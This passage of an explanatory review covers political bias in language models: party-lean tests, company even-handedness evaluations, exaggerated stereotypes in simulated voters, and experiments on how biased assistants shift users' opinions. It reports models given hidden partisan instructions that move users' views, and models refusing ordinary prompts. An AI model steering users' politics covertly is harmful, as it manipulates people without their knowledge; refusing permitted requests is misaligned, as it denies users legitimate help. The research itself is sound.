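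| Model | Mostly neutral issues, out of 107 | Gap to Social Democrats | Gap to Moderates | Gap to Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT (ChatGPT's model) | 77 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

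All six models were slightly closer to the Social Democrats than to any other party. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model. They conclude that no model clearly favours a party.

Even the Social Democrats' small advantage may have little to do with the models' politics. The study codes every party as −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each issue, never 0 (neutral). A model that wrote only neutral texts would be closest to the party with the fewest strong positions, whatever its politics. This matters most for GPT, which was mainly neutral on 77 issues.

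The "neutral" prompts weren't entirely neutral, either. The researchers' example on the euro asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt it, which invites a supportive answer. No model wrote mainly opposing texts on any issue when given these prompts. To some extent, the models supported whatever the prompt proposed. Apart from Grok, they averaged 0.83 in favour of a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the first is a progressive proposal and the second a conservative one.

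Differences between models are more informative, because every model received the same prompts. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. Its average support for making health and education staff report undocumented migrants was 1.22, compared with −0.03 for the other five models. It was also more supportive of allowing prison sentences for children (1.40 versus 0.63) and banning burqas in public (1.36 versus 0.54). Overall, it was about as close to the Moderates as to the Social Democrats.

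In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, who worked on the study, links Grok's results to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. Her explanation is plausible, but the study didn't investigate why the models differed.

All these figures depend on Gemini's grading. The researchers have set aside 540 texts for two people to grade independently, but that check isn't finished. Gemini also graded only which side each text supports, so the figures wouldn't show whether a model argued both sides but argued one badly.

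### Paired prompts and the companies' own tests

A paired-prompt test can detect that kind of unequal treatment. It makes the same request from two political sides and compares the answers, as Phan and colleagues did with criticism of Christianity and Islam. Anthropic published the results of a large test of this kind in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes, and graded the answers on three criteria:

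- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether the model acknowledges counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Opus acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers. Llama refused most often, at 9%.

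These scores measure equal treatment, not a position on the political spectrum. A low score doesn't show which side got the worse answers, and a model with a high score could still lean left on a questionnaire. The comparison between companies also isn't quite fair, because Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that it had recently updated to ask for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. GPT-5 might have done better with similar instructions.

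OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Each answer gets a score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The Decoder describes one example in which a user asked why the US spends money on "endless wars" instead of healthcare or education. An answer that openly agreed with the criticism scored 0.67.

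OpenAI's o3 had the worst average score, 0.138, and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, and strongly worded liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. The scale is strict, since even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score 0.

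OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, for example, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI doesn't give a figure for political conversations alone.

Both companies evaluated their own models and chose graders from among the models being tested. Anthropic's main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's was GPT-5 thinking. The companies also had reasons to want good results. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

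Anthropic checked its results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for a polite answer that avoided the request, or for two helpful answers when one was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked those pairs down. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on what the grader counts as equal treatment. Agreement between graders also doesn't rule out a bias they share.

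Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with a different grader. It has continued to report on the political even-handedness of its newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Users can also judge models' answers directly. In Andrew Hall's research, the users who saw a left-leaning slant in the answers included both Republicans and Democrats, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

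### Which findings hold across tests

Language models show a left lean in tests based on questionnaires, poll questions and parliamentary votes. These tests use different questions and scoring methods, so one badly designed test can't explain the lean. But they all force the model to choose between fixed answers, which can exaggerate a slight preference.

The lean is less consistent when models write freely. Bruinsma and colleagues found that all the models leaned towards the Democrats relative to the Republicans in the American version of the writing test, but no party had a clear advantage in Sweden. They suggest that this is because Swedish politics as a whole is further to the left, so the same views would look more moderate there. The number of parties may also matter, because a model with a slight lean will still be closer to one of two parties but can fall between several in Sweden.

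The University of Copenhagen's *Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a Danish study in which the models' apparent slant varied with the task, even within one country. Researchers gave several leading models the statements from a Danish website that matches voters with candidates. The models all came out in the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and a green party called The Alternative. The researchers then had chatbots recommend parties to fictitious voters with views taken from real candidates' answers. The chatbots disproportionately often recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, but also the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. The models' positions on the questionnaire would not have been enough to predict these recommendations.

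## Measuring how far models exaggerate groups and parties

Testing whether a model has a realistic picture of Democrats, pensioners or women requires different measures from testing which way it leans. Early tests of stereotyping checked whether a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to an alternative. CrowS-Pairs (2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, and the score depends on which sentence the model gives a higher probability. StereoSet (2021) compares a stereotyped continuation of a text with an opposite one and a meaningless one. BBQ (2022) asks questions about very short stories. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a ride outside a shop, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The story doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

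In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues found problems with many of the items in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two similar benchmarks. Some items didn't express a recognisable stereotype. Some pairs of sentences differed in more than the group they mentioned, so a model could prefer one sentence for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked six models which of two sentences was more plausible when only the name of the party or politician differed. The models made 600 positive associations with the Democrats and 48 with the Republicans. This was another forced choice, so the count may greatly overstate a slight preference. Tests of this kind also can't show exaggeration, because no survey or other source gives a true figure for how much more plausible a compliment is about one party than about the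 other.

### Comparing a model's estimates with survey answers

Jeoung and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions that real Democrats and Republicans had already answered. They borrowed formulas that the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues had published in 2016 to describe human stereotypes. One of them measures representativeness, or how strongly a trait distinguishes one group from another:

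representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

P(trait | group) is the share of the group that has the trait. If 20% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats want people to pay all their own medical costs, the representativeness of that view for Republicans is 20 / 4 = 5, although four in five Republicans don't hold it.

Another formula measures how far an estimate stretches the real difference between the parties:

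estimated mean = (1 + γ) × party's own mean − γ × other party's mean

The Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for the amount of exaggeration. Suppose Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale, Democrats average 3, and a model puts Republicans at 5.6:

5.6 = (1 + γ) × 5 − γ × 3 = 5 + 2γ, so γ = 0.3

The estimate is 0.6 points too high, which is 30% of the real two-point gap, so γ is 0.3. A γ of 0 means the estimate is accurate, and a negative γ means it understates the difference. If the model exaggerated Democrats by the same amount, it would put them at 2.4, and the gap between the parties would grow from 2 points to 3.2. In general, equal exaggeration on both sides multiplies the gap by 1 + 2γ.

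The same formula works for people's guesses. Applying it to the guesses about environmental attitudes in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* gives a γ of about 3.7 for Democrats' guess about Republicans and −0.45 for Republicans' guess about Democrats. The 3.7 is so high partly because the real gap between the parties was only 0.42 points. A one-point error produces a γ of 0.5 when the real gap is two points and a γ of 10 when it is 0.1 points.

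### How much the models exaggerated the parties

Jeoung and colleagues used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, on subjects such as abortion, defence spending and health insurance. For each question, respondents had placed themselves and the two parties on a scale. The researchers asked six models to place the parties on the same scales. They ran a similar test with a questionnaire on moral values that 919 people had answered.

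| Who made the estimate | γ on political questions | γ on moral values |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.44 (1.16) | no data |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 (2.19) | −0.33 (2.18) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 (1.75) | 0.90 (0.51) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 (1.74) | 0.02 (0.54) |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 (0.71) | 0.60 (1.13) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 (0.86) | 0.27 (0.50) |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 (1.03) | 0.45 (0.67) |

All six models exaggerated the parties' political positions more than the survey respondents did on average, putting Republicans too far to the right and Democrats too far to the left. On moral values, most models overstated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority but were nearly right about harm and purity. Llama 3 8B was the exception and understated several Republican values.

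Many of the standard deviations, shown in brackets, are larger than the averages beside them, so the ranking of the models and the smaller differences between models and people are unreliable. An average γ of 1.66 also can't describe a typical question. If the real means were 5 for Republicans and 3 for Democrats, it would put Republicans at 8.3 on a scale that ends at 7. The highest values probably come from questions on which the parties are close together, where small errors produce a large γ.

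The survey respondents described their own views, while the models described "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". A party's programme can be more extreme than the views of its average supporter, so some of the measured exaggeration may accurately describe the party. The respondents also had to place the parties, so comparing those placements with the models' is fairer.

Jeoung and colleagues then tried to find out whether distinctive answers cause the exaggeration. They used a formula that relates the size of the error to representativeness:

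estimated mean − real mean = ε × (representativeness of the two most distinctive answers − 1)

If 30% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats choose those two answers, the representativeness is 3, and an estimate 0.6 points too high gives an ε of 0.3. For Democrats, whose scores are lower, the formula reverses the sign. The average ε was positive for most models. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models, like people, give too much weight to distinctive answers.

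But ε is positive whenever a model exaggerates, whatever the reason. Showing that models exaggerate most on the questions where representativeness is highest would be more convincing. The study is good evidence that these models exaggerated the parties but weaker evidence about why. All six models are now old, so the exact amounts may not apply to current chatbots.

### How strongly a group predicts an answer

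Some companies and researchers use models in place of survey respondents, for example to estimate how different groups would react to a product or policy. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested whether the simulated answers depend too heavily on a person's group. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They gave four models the profiles of real respondents and asked how each person would answer. The American profiles contained age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party.

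For each question, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. Statisticians call this share η² (eta squared):

η² = variation between groups / total variation

stereotyping index = η² in the model's answers − η² in people's answers

A made-up example with four people shows how the calculation works:

| Who answered | Conservatives | Liberals | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
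| Real people | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 0.2 |
| Model | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 1.0 |

The overall average is 2.5. The total variation is the sum of each person's squared distance from 2.5, which is 5 for the real people. The variation between groups is the same sum with each answer replaced by its group's average, which is 1. So η² is 1 / 5, or 0.2. In the model's answers, all the variation is between the groups, so η² is 1 and the stereotyping index is 0.8.

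In this example, the model gets the average of both groups exactly right but makes everyone in a group agree. A positive index can therefore mean that a model pushes groups too far apart, makes the members of each group too similar, or both. Either way, the model over-determines opinions, meaning it treats a person's group as a stronger predictor of their opinions than it is.

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Among real people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. On whether a woman's place is in the home, political views explain about 10% of the variation among real people and 60% to 69% in the models' answers. In the world survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the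 government should do more to provide for everyone, but the gap among simulated people was 74 points.

Most of the effects were much smaller. In the US survey, the median index ranged from 0.026 to 0.104 depending on the model and the wording, so a person's group typically explained 3 to 10 percentage points more of the variation than it should have. The index works only for questions whose answers can be put in order, which was true of just three of the ten American questions. A related measure that works for all ten showed significant exaggeration in 22 of 40 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

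Chance could also explain some of the smaller effects. The researchers calculated the human figures from the full surveys, but ran the models on only about 100 respondents per question. Small groups differ by chance, which raises η² even when the group doesn't matter. If 100 random answers came from seven political groups, politics would appear to explain about 6% of the variation, or (7 − 1) / (100 − 1). That is as large as many of the median indexes, but far too small to explain the result for banks.

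The question format may also matter. A model that picks the most likely answer for each person will exaggerate modest differences between groups, much as greedy decoding does. But the index stayed positive when the researchers asked for a probability for each answer, so the format is probably not the whole explanation.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. With the probability format, the median index in the US survey was 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.059 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With single answers in the world survey, it was 0.136 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.030 for Llama 3.1 8B. The small Llama model's low scores aren't necessarily a good sign, because its predictions were often less accurate, and random errors lower the index by weakening the link between groups and answers.

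None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than a lookup table of the most common answers among people with similar backgrounds. On the US survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, the best model tied with it, and a standard statistical method reached 62.2%. On the world survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% for models giving single answers. The models were much better at reproducing the population's spread of answers, especially when they gave probabilities.

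A company that checks only the overall spread could therefore miss serious errors about groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated how often a company would choose the wrong group if it used Sonnet's single answers to find the one with the highest share of people at the top end of an answer scale. It would be wrong in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international comparisons, the model showed a gap of at least 25 points between groups that actually differ by no more than 10.

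### How 85% accuracy can hide large group errors

Researchers can also check simulated people against survey respondents' reports of how they voted. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B predict the votes of 10,912 Americans who had voted for a main-party candidate in 2012, 2016 or 2020. The models based each prediction on a profile of the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics.

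For 2020, Claude predicted 84.8% of the votes correctly and Llama 85.8%. In the two earlier elections, their accuracy was between 79% and 83%. The overall result for 2020 was also close, with the Democratic share off by 3.1 percentage points for Claude and 1.4 for Llama. But both models made much larger errors about some groups. The table gives Claude's predicted Democratic share minus the share that the group reported, in percentage points:

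| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| People with at most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

Llama also made men and less-educated voters too Republican in every election, by up to 16.2 points.

A model can have high accuracy and still make large errors about a group, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the group's total but not in the accuracy score. Imagine 100 men, of whom 50 voted for the Democrat and 50 for the Republican. A model that is 85% accurate gets 15 of them wrong. If it wrongly predicts a Democratic vote for eight of them and a Republican vote for the other seven, the predicted Democratic share is 51%. If it wrongly predicts a Republican vote for all 15, the predicted share falls to 35%. At 85% accuracy, the error in a group's vote share can therefore be anything from 0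 to 15 points.

Errors can also cancel out between groups. For 2020, Claude portrayed men as 10.6 points too Republican and women as 3.5 points too Democratic, so its overall error was only about 3 points.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly does little to correct its mistakes. Claude gave the same answer in all five attempts for more than 99% of voters, so taking its most common answer repeated the original mistakes.

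To measure whether the models exaggerated the differences between groups, Qi and colleagues calculated "gap amplification". For two groups, this is the predicted gap divided by the real one, so 1 is accurate, a higher number means exaggeration and a lower number means flattening. For 2020, the results with full profiles were:

| Difference between groups | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.58 | 2.34 |
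| Education | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Race | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The gender figure is high partly because the real gap was small. The published ratios imply that men and women in the sample differed by about 5.5 points, while Claude's simulated men and women differed by almost 20. The error is still large, and it fits the GPT-4o simulation described earlier, in which the simulated men were far more Republican than real men.

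The models were much more accurate about race. Racial groups differ widely in how they vote, so there is less room to exaggerate the differences. The largest racial error in 2020 was for Native Americans, whom both models made about 14 points too Democratic, but the sample included only 89 of them, so that estimate is imprecise. The error for Black voters was at most one point.

The researchers also gave the models only one fact about a voter. When Claude knew only the person's gender, it chose one candidate in all 20 attempts for women and the other in all 20 attempts for men, a gap about 18 times the real one. Race alone produced a gap 3.1 times the real one, and education alone 4.8 times. Llama exaggerated in the same direction but less consistently, and it refused to answer half of the prompts that contained only a gender. Giving the models a full profile reduced the exaggeration, though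 much of it remained for gender.

### When models flatten groups and when they caricature them

Other studies find that models show too little difference between groups. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to invent people and describe their politics, religion and other characteristics. Each prompt indicated a gender, ethnicity or generation, directly or through a name. GPT-4o mini made 499 of 500 people with male names liberal, and all 500 with female names. When the prompt stated the gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B also made at least 98% of both men and women liberal. The real political difference between men and women almost disappeared among these invented people.

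The same models could also produce extreme differences. When the prompt said that the person was a Baby Boomer, Llama made the person conservative every time, Claude did so 90% of the time, and Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, did so 78% of the time. Command R+ also made 70% of men conservative but only 18% of women, and 60% of white people but no Black people.

Both patterns could have the same cause. Suppose a model assigns the probabilities in this made-up table, but always writes the more likely answer:

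| Group | Probability of "liberal" | Share the model makes liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 75% | 100% |
| Men | 60% | 100% |
| Baby Boomers | 45% | 0% |

Women and men differ by 15 points in the probabilities but not in the answers, because both groups are on the same side of 50%. Men and Baby Boomers also differ by 15 points in the probabilities, but they are on opposite sides of 50%, so their answers differ by 100 points. The model therefore erases the first difference and exaggerates the second. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and real models follow this pattern less strictly, but it fits the results for Baby Boomers well.

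A left-leaning model would tend to keep most groups on the liberal side unless the prompt strongly hints that the person is conservative, for example by stating their ideology. Gender is usually a weak hint. Chen, Zhu and Zheng included each American's political views in the profile, which may be one reason they found caricature where Wang and colleagues mostly found flattening. The available answers also affect the results. Qi and colleagues made the models choose between two candidates, so a small difference between men and women was enough for the models to assign them to opposite parties.

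Direct labels can produce stronger stereotypes than names. Claude made 90% of people conservative when the prompt labelled them Baby Boomers, but 26% when they had names typical of that generation. The implicit associations discussed earlier showed the opposite pattern, appearing mainly when the researchers avoided direct questions. A first name is only a weak clue to someone's age, and post-training may discourage generalisations about Baby Boomers less than those about race.

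A model can flatten and caricature a group at the same time. If it portrays every Baby Boomer as conservative, it exaggerates the difference between generations and leaves out liberal Boomers. A claim that models "flatten minorities" could refer to the differences between groups or the variety within each group, and measuring one may reveal little about the other.

The direction of the error can also change from group to group, so no single correction would fix it. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared social networks simulated by language models with people's reports of how much contact they have with supporters of each party. The models overestimated contact with Democrats for some groups and underestimated it for others. They underestimated contact with Republicans for most of the groups with the largest errors.

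### Women in the European Parliament

Models can also overlook a smaller group by treating its members as if they belonged to a larger one. In *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) gave five models speeches from the European Parliament and asked whether each speaker was male or female. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, mistook 71% of the women for men but only 18% of the men for women. It was right about 60% of the time overall, and would have done almost as well by answering "male" every time, since 59% of the speakers in the test were men.

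Formal speeches contain few clues to a speaker's gender, so a high error rate isn't surprising. A model with no useful evidence will get the most answers right by guessing that speakers are men, the more common gender, but almost all its mistakes will then be about women. GPT-4o's mistakes were more evenly divided between men and women, although its overall accuracy was only 61%.

The researchers also asked the models to predict how each member had voted after giving a speech. They ran the test with no gender given, with each member's correct gender, with every member labelled male, and with every member labelled female. Most models were least accurate when every member was labelled female. Mistral Large's accuracy fell from 75.4% with no gender given to 70.6%, and Llama's fell from 67.1% to 63.3%. GPT-4o's results hardly changed.

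The speeches and votes were the same each time, so the label caused the drop. Accuracy fell most for votes against a proposal, which would fit a stereotype of women as more agreeable. Accuracy scores can't confirm that, because they don't show what the models assumed about women. Some of the drop could also come from giving male politicians the wrong gender, but labelling every politician male didn't cause a similar drop for Llama or Mistral.

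The models predicted votes more accurately for left-leaning and centrist groups than for those at either extreme, and did worse on the far left than on the far right. Telling them which political group a member belonged to improved their predictions for both extremes. A party label can therefore make a model's portrayal of a politician more accurate, even though similar labels led to caricature in simulated surveys. Members of the same group in the European Parliament vote together about 95% of the time, so the label is a strong predictor there.

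### The Dutch test of voting advice

In October 2025, a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of how ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat match voters with parties. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked which party each voter should choose. The authority compared the advice with results from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that match voters' answers with the parties' positions.

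*AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), reports that chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. The test used the same number of voter profiles for each of more than ten parties, so any two parties should together come first in less than 20% of cases. The chatbots almost never recommended smaller parties such as the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the Farmer–Citizen Movement (BBB), even to voters whose views matched those parties exactly.

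Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that one party on each side had absorbed the votes in its part of the political spectrum. This is a kind of caricature, which treats a voter with some right-wing views as a PVV voter and one with some left-wing views as a GroenLinks-PvdA voter. The caricature doesn't favour one side overall, so a test that only measures whether chatbots lean left or right could miss it.

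The chatbots may have chosen these parties because the parties are the clearest examples of left and right, much as people think of red hair when they think of the Irish. Or the parties may have been the most familiar, since polls showed both winning the most seats and the media covered them heavily. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often, so familiarity doesn't explain everything.

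The comparison with voting websites has limits, because StemWijzer and Kieskompas also depend on choices about which issues to include and how to match voters with parties. A disagreement therefore doesn't always mean the chatbot is wrong. But a chatbot is still wrong if it almost never recommends a party to voters who share all of that party's views. The authority also used artificial profiles, and real users might describe themselves less completely or ask about particular issues instead of requesting a recommendation.

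## What exposure does to people's views

To find out whether biased chatbots make their users more biased, researchers have to randomly assign people to biased or unbiased answers and measure their beliefs afterwards. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell cause from effect, since people who already dislike a party may choose a chatbot that criticises it. To test whether a chatbot reinforces stereotypes, researchers also have to ask participants about groups, for example what share of Democrats they think belong to a union.

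Few experiments do all of this. Most measure opinions on issues instead, such as whether the death penalty should be legal. People can change their minds about the death penalty without changing how they see its supporters, so these experiments are weak evidence about stereotypes.

People's beliefs about who supports the opposing party affect how they feel about those supporters. In Ahler and Sood's study, people who learned the party's true make-up felt less socially distant from its supporters. A chatbot that exaggerates how many supporters fit the party's stereotype might increase that distance, even without criticising the party.

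### Ordinary summaries of history

The closest test of how a chatbot's unprompted bias affects opinions is *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that demanded more teaching on ethnic minorities. Each person read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate.

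The readers then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

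The default effect is statistically significant but small. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the GPT-4o reader would be the more liberal about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Shu and colleagues describe the effect as a shift from a moderate position to a somewhat liberal one. This makes the shift sound larger than it is, because the two averages are barely on either side of the halfway point between those labels.

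Even this small effect is uncertain. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. This could be because an effect of 0.1 is harder to detect in a smaller group, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in all three. Slightly more liberals may also have happened to get the default summaries, which would raise the average without anyone changing their mind. With about 480 people per version, chance alone would typically produce a difference of around 0.05 points.

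Wikipedia may itself be slanted, so the experiment can only compare GPT-4o's influence with Wikipedia's. Both events were protests, one by workers and one by students. GPT-4o also gave a liberal framing to many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, but its framing of taxes or defence might differ. Aldahoul and colleagues, by contrast, detected no effect on voters from a model that had not been told to take a side.

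### Tools that take a side on purpose

Opinions move further when researchers make the AI argue for one side. In the two experiments of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some had an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences and always favoured one answer. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view," and the AI continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution.

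Afterwards, people who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

The suggestions also influenced people more while they were writing than when they read them as plain text. People may become more committed to a view once they have put it in their own essay, even if a program supplied part of the sentence. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who accepted none of the suggestions also changed their views. In a similar 2023 experiment with more than 1,500 people, those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as those who wrote without AI (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

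Conversations can have a similar effect. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and revised it.

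Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Almost half the participants had asked the model for its opinion, so it isn't surprising that they took some of its advice.

The other task dealt with little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that makes divorce harder. The biased versions of the chatbot often moved people towards the chatbot's side, including people from the opposing party. But the neutral version also moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on topics that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing. GPT-3.5 may have had a left slant even without instructions, or people might have liked the ideas more once they understood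 them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that learned about the topics without a chatbot.

These experiments show what a biased AI could do to people's opinions, not what ordinary products do. The researchers made the AI push in one direction every time, whereas ChatGPT's model was mainly neutral on most issues in the Swedish election test. In the history experiment, liberal instructions had about twice the effect of GPT-4o's default. Both teams also measured opinions right after the task, and a survey answer given just after writing an essay is weak evidence that someone's vote will change. Even so, Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete study, told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election.

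The results are more relevant to a company that wants to influence its users. Such a company could put similar instructions in its system prompt. The changes to Grok in July 2025 showed how quickly such instructions can shift a model's answers.

### Whether warnings help

In the autocomplete experiments, warning people about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect on their views. In the chatbot study by Fisher and colleagues, participants who noticed the bias changed their views as much as the others. Those who said they knew more about AI changed theirs slightly less, but they may also have differed in other ways.

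A more pointed warning did make ChatGPT less persuasive in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT try to change their minds. Without a warning, their agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

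Other participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party. They also saw a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by only 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 0.28

These people wrote more and argued back more, which suggests they were resisting the chatbot's arguments and not just ignoring them. A general message that AI models have biases that companies try to correct had less effect than a warning about the opposing party.

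The wording may therefore explain why this warning worked and the ones about autocomplete didn't. The setting may also matter, because ChatGPT's messages were openly meant to persuade, which gave people something to argue with, while an autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of a person's own sentence. An experiment would have to vary both the wording and the setting to find out which matters more.

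Even with the strong warning, ChatGPT kept 72% of its persuasive effect. But ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' view, so the warning also made people less likely to abandon the mistaken belief completely. The share who did so fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could make its corrections less effective, whether or not the accusation is true.

### Chatbots that inform people or move them to the middle

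Looking up politics with a chatbot doesn't seem to leave people worse informed. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports a survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used one to find information relevant to their vote.

The institute, part of the UK government, then ran experiments with 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, and researched two of those subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine. They came to believe true claims more and false claims less, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. This held even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

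This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots give voters many false beliefs. It is weaker evidence about slant, because someone could learn ten true facts about immigration that all support the same policy and still score as better informed.

Researchers have also built chatbots to reduce polarisation. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), 811 Americans talked to GPT-4o about US support for Ukraine. One version argued for keeping support at its current level, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. It reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a control version, and the effect was still significant a month later. The comparison may overstate the effect, because the control version had instructions to make people more confident in the opinions they already held.

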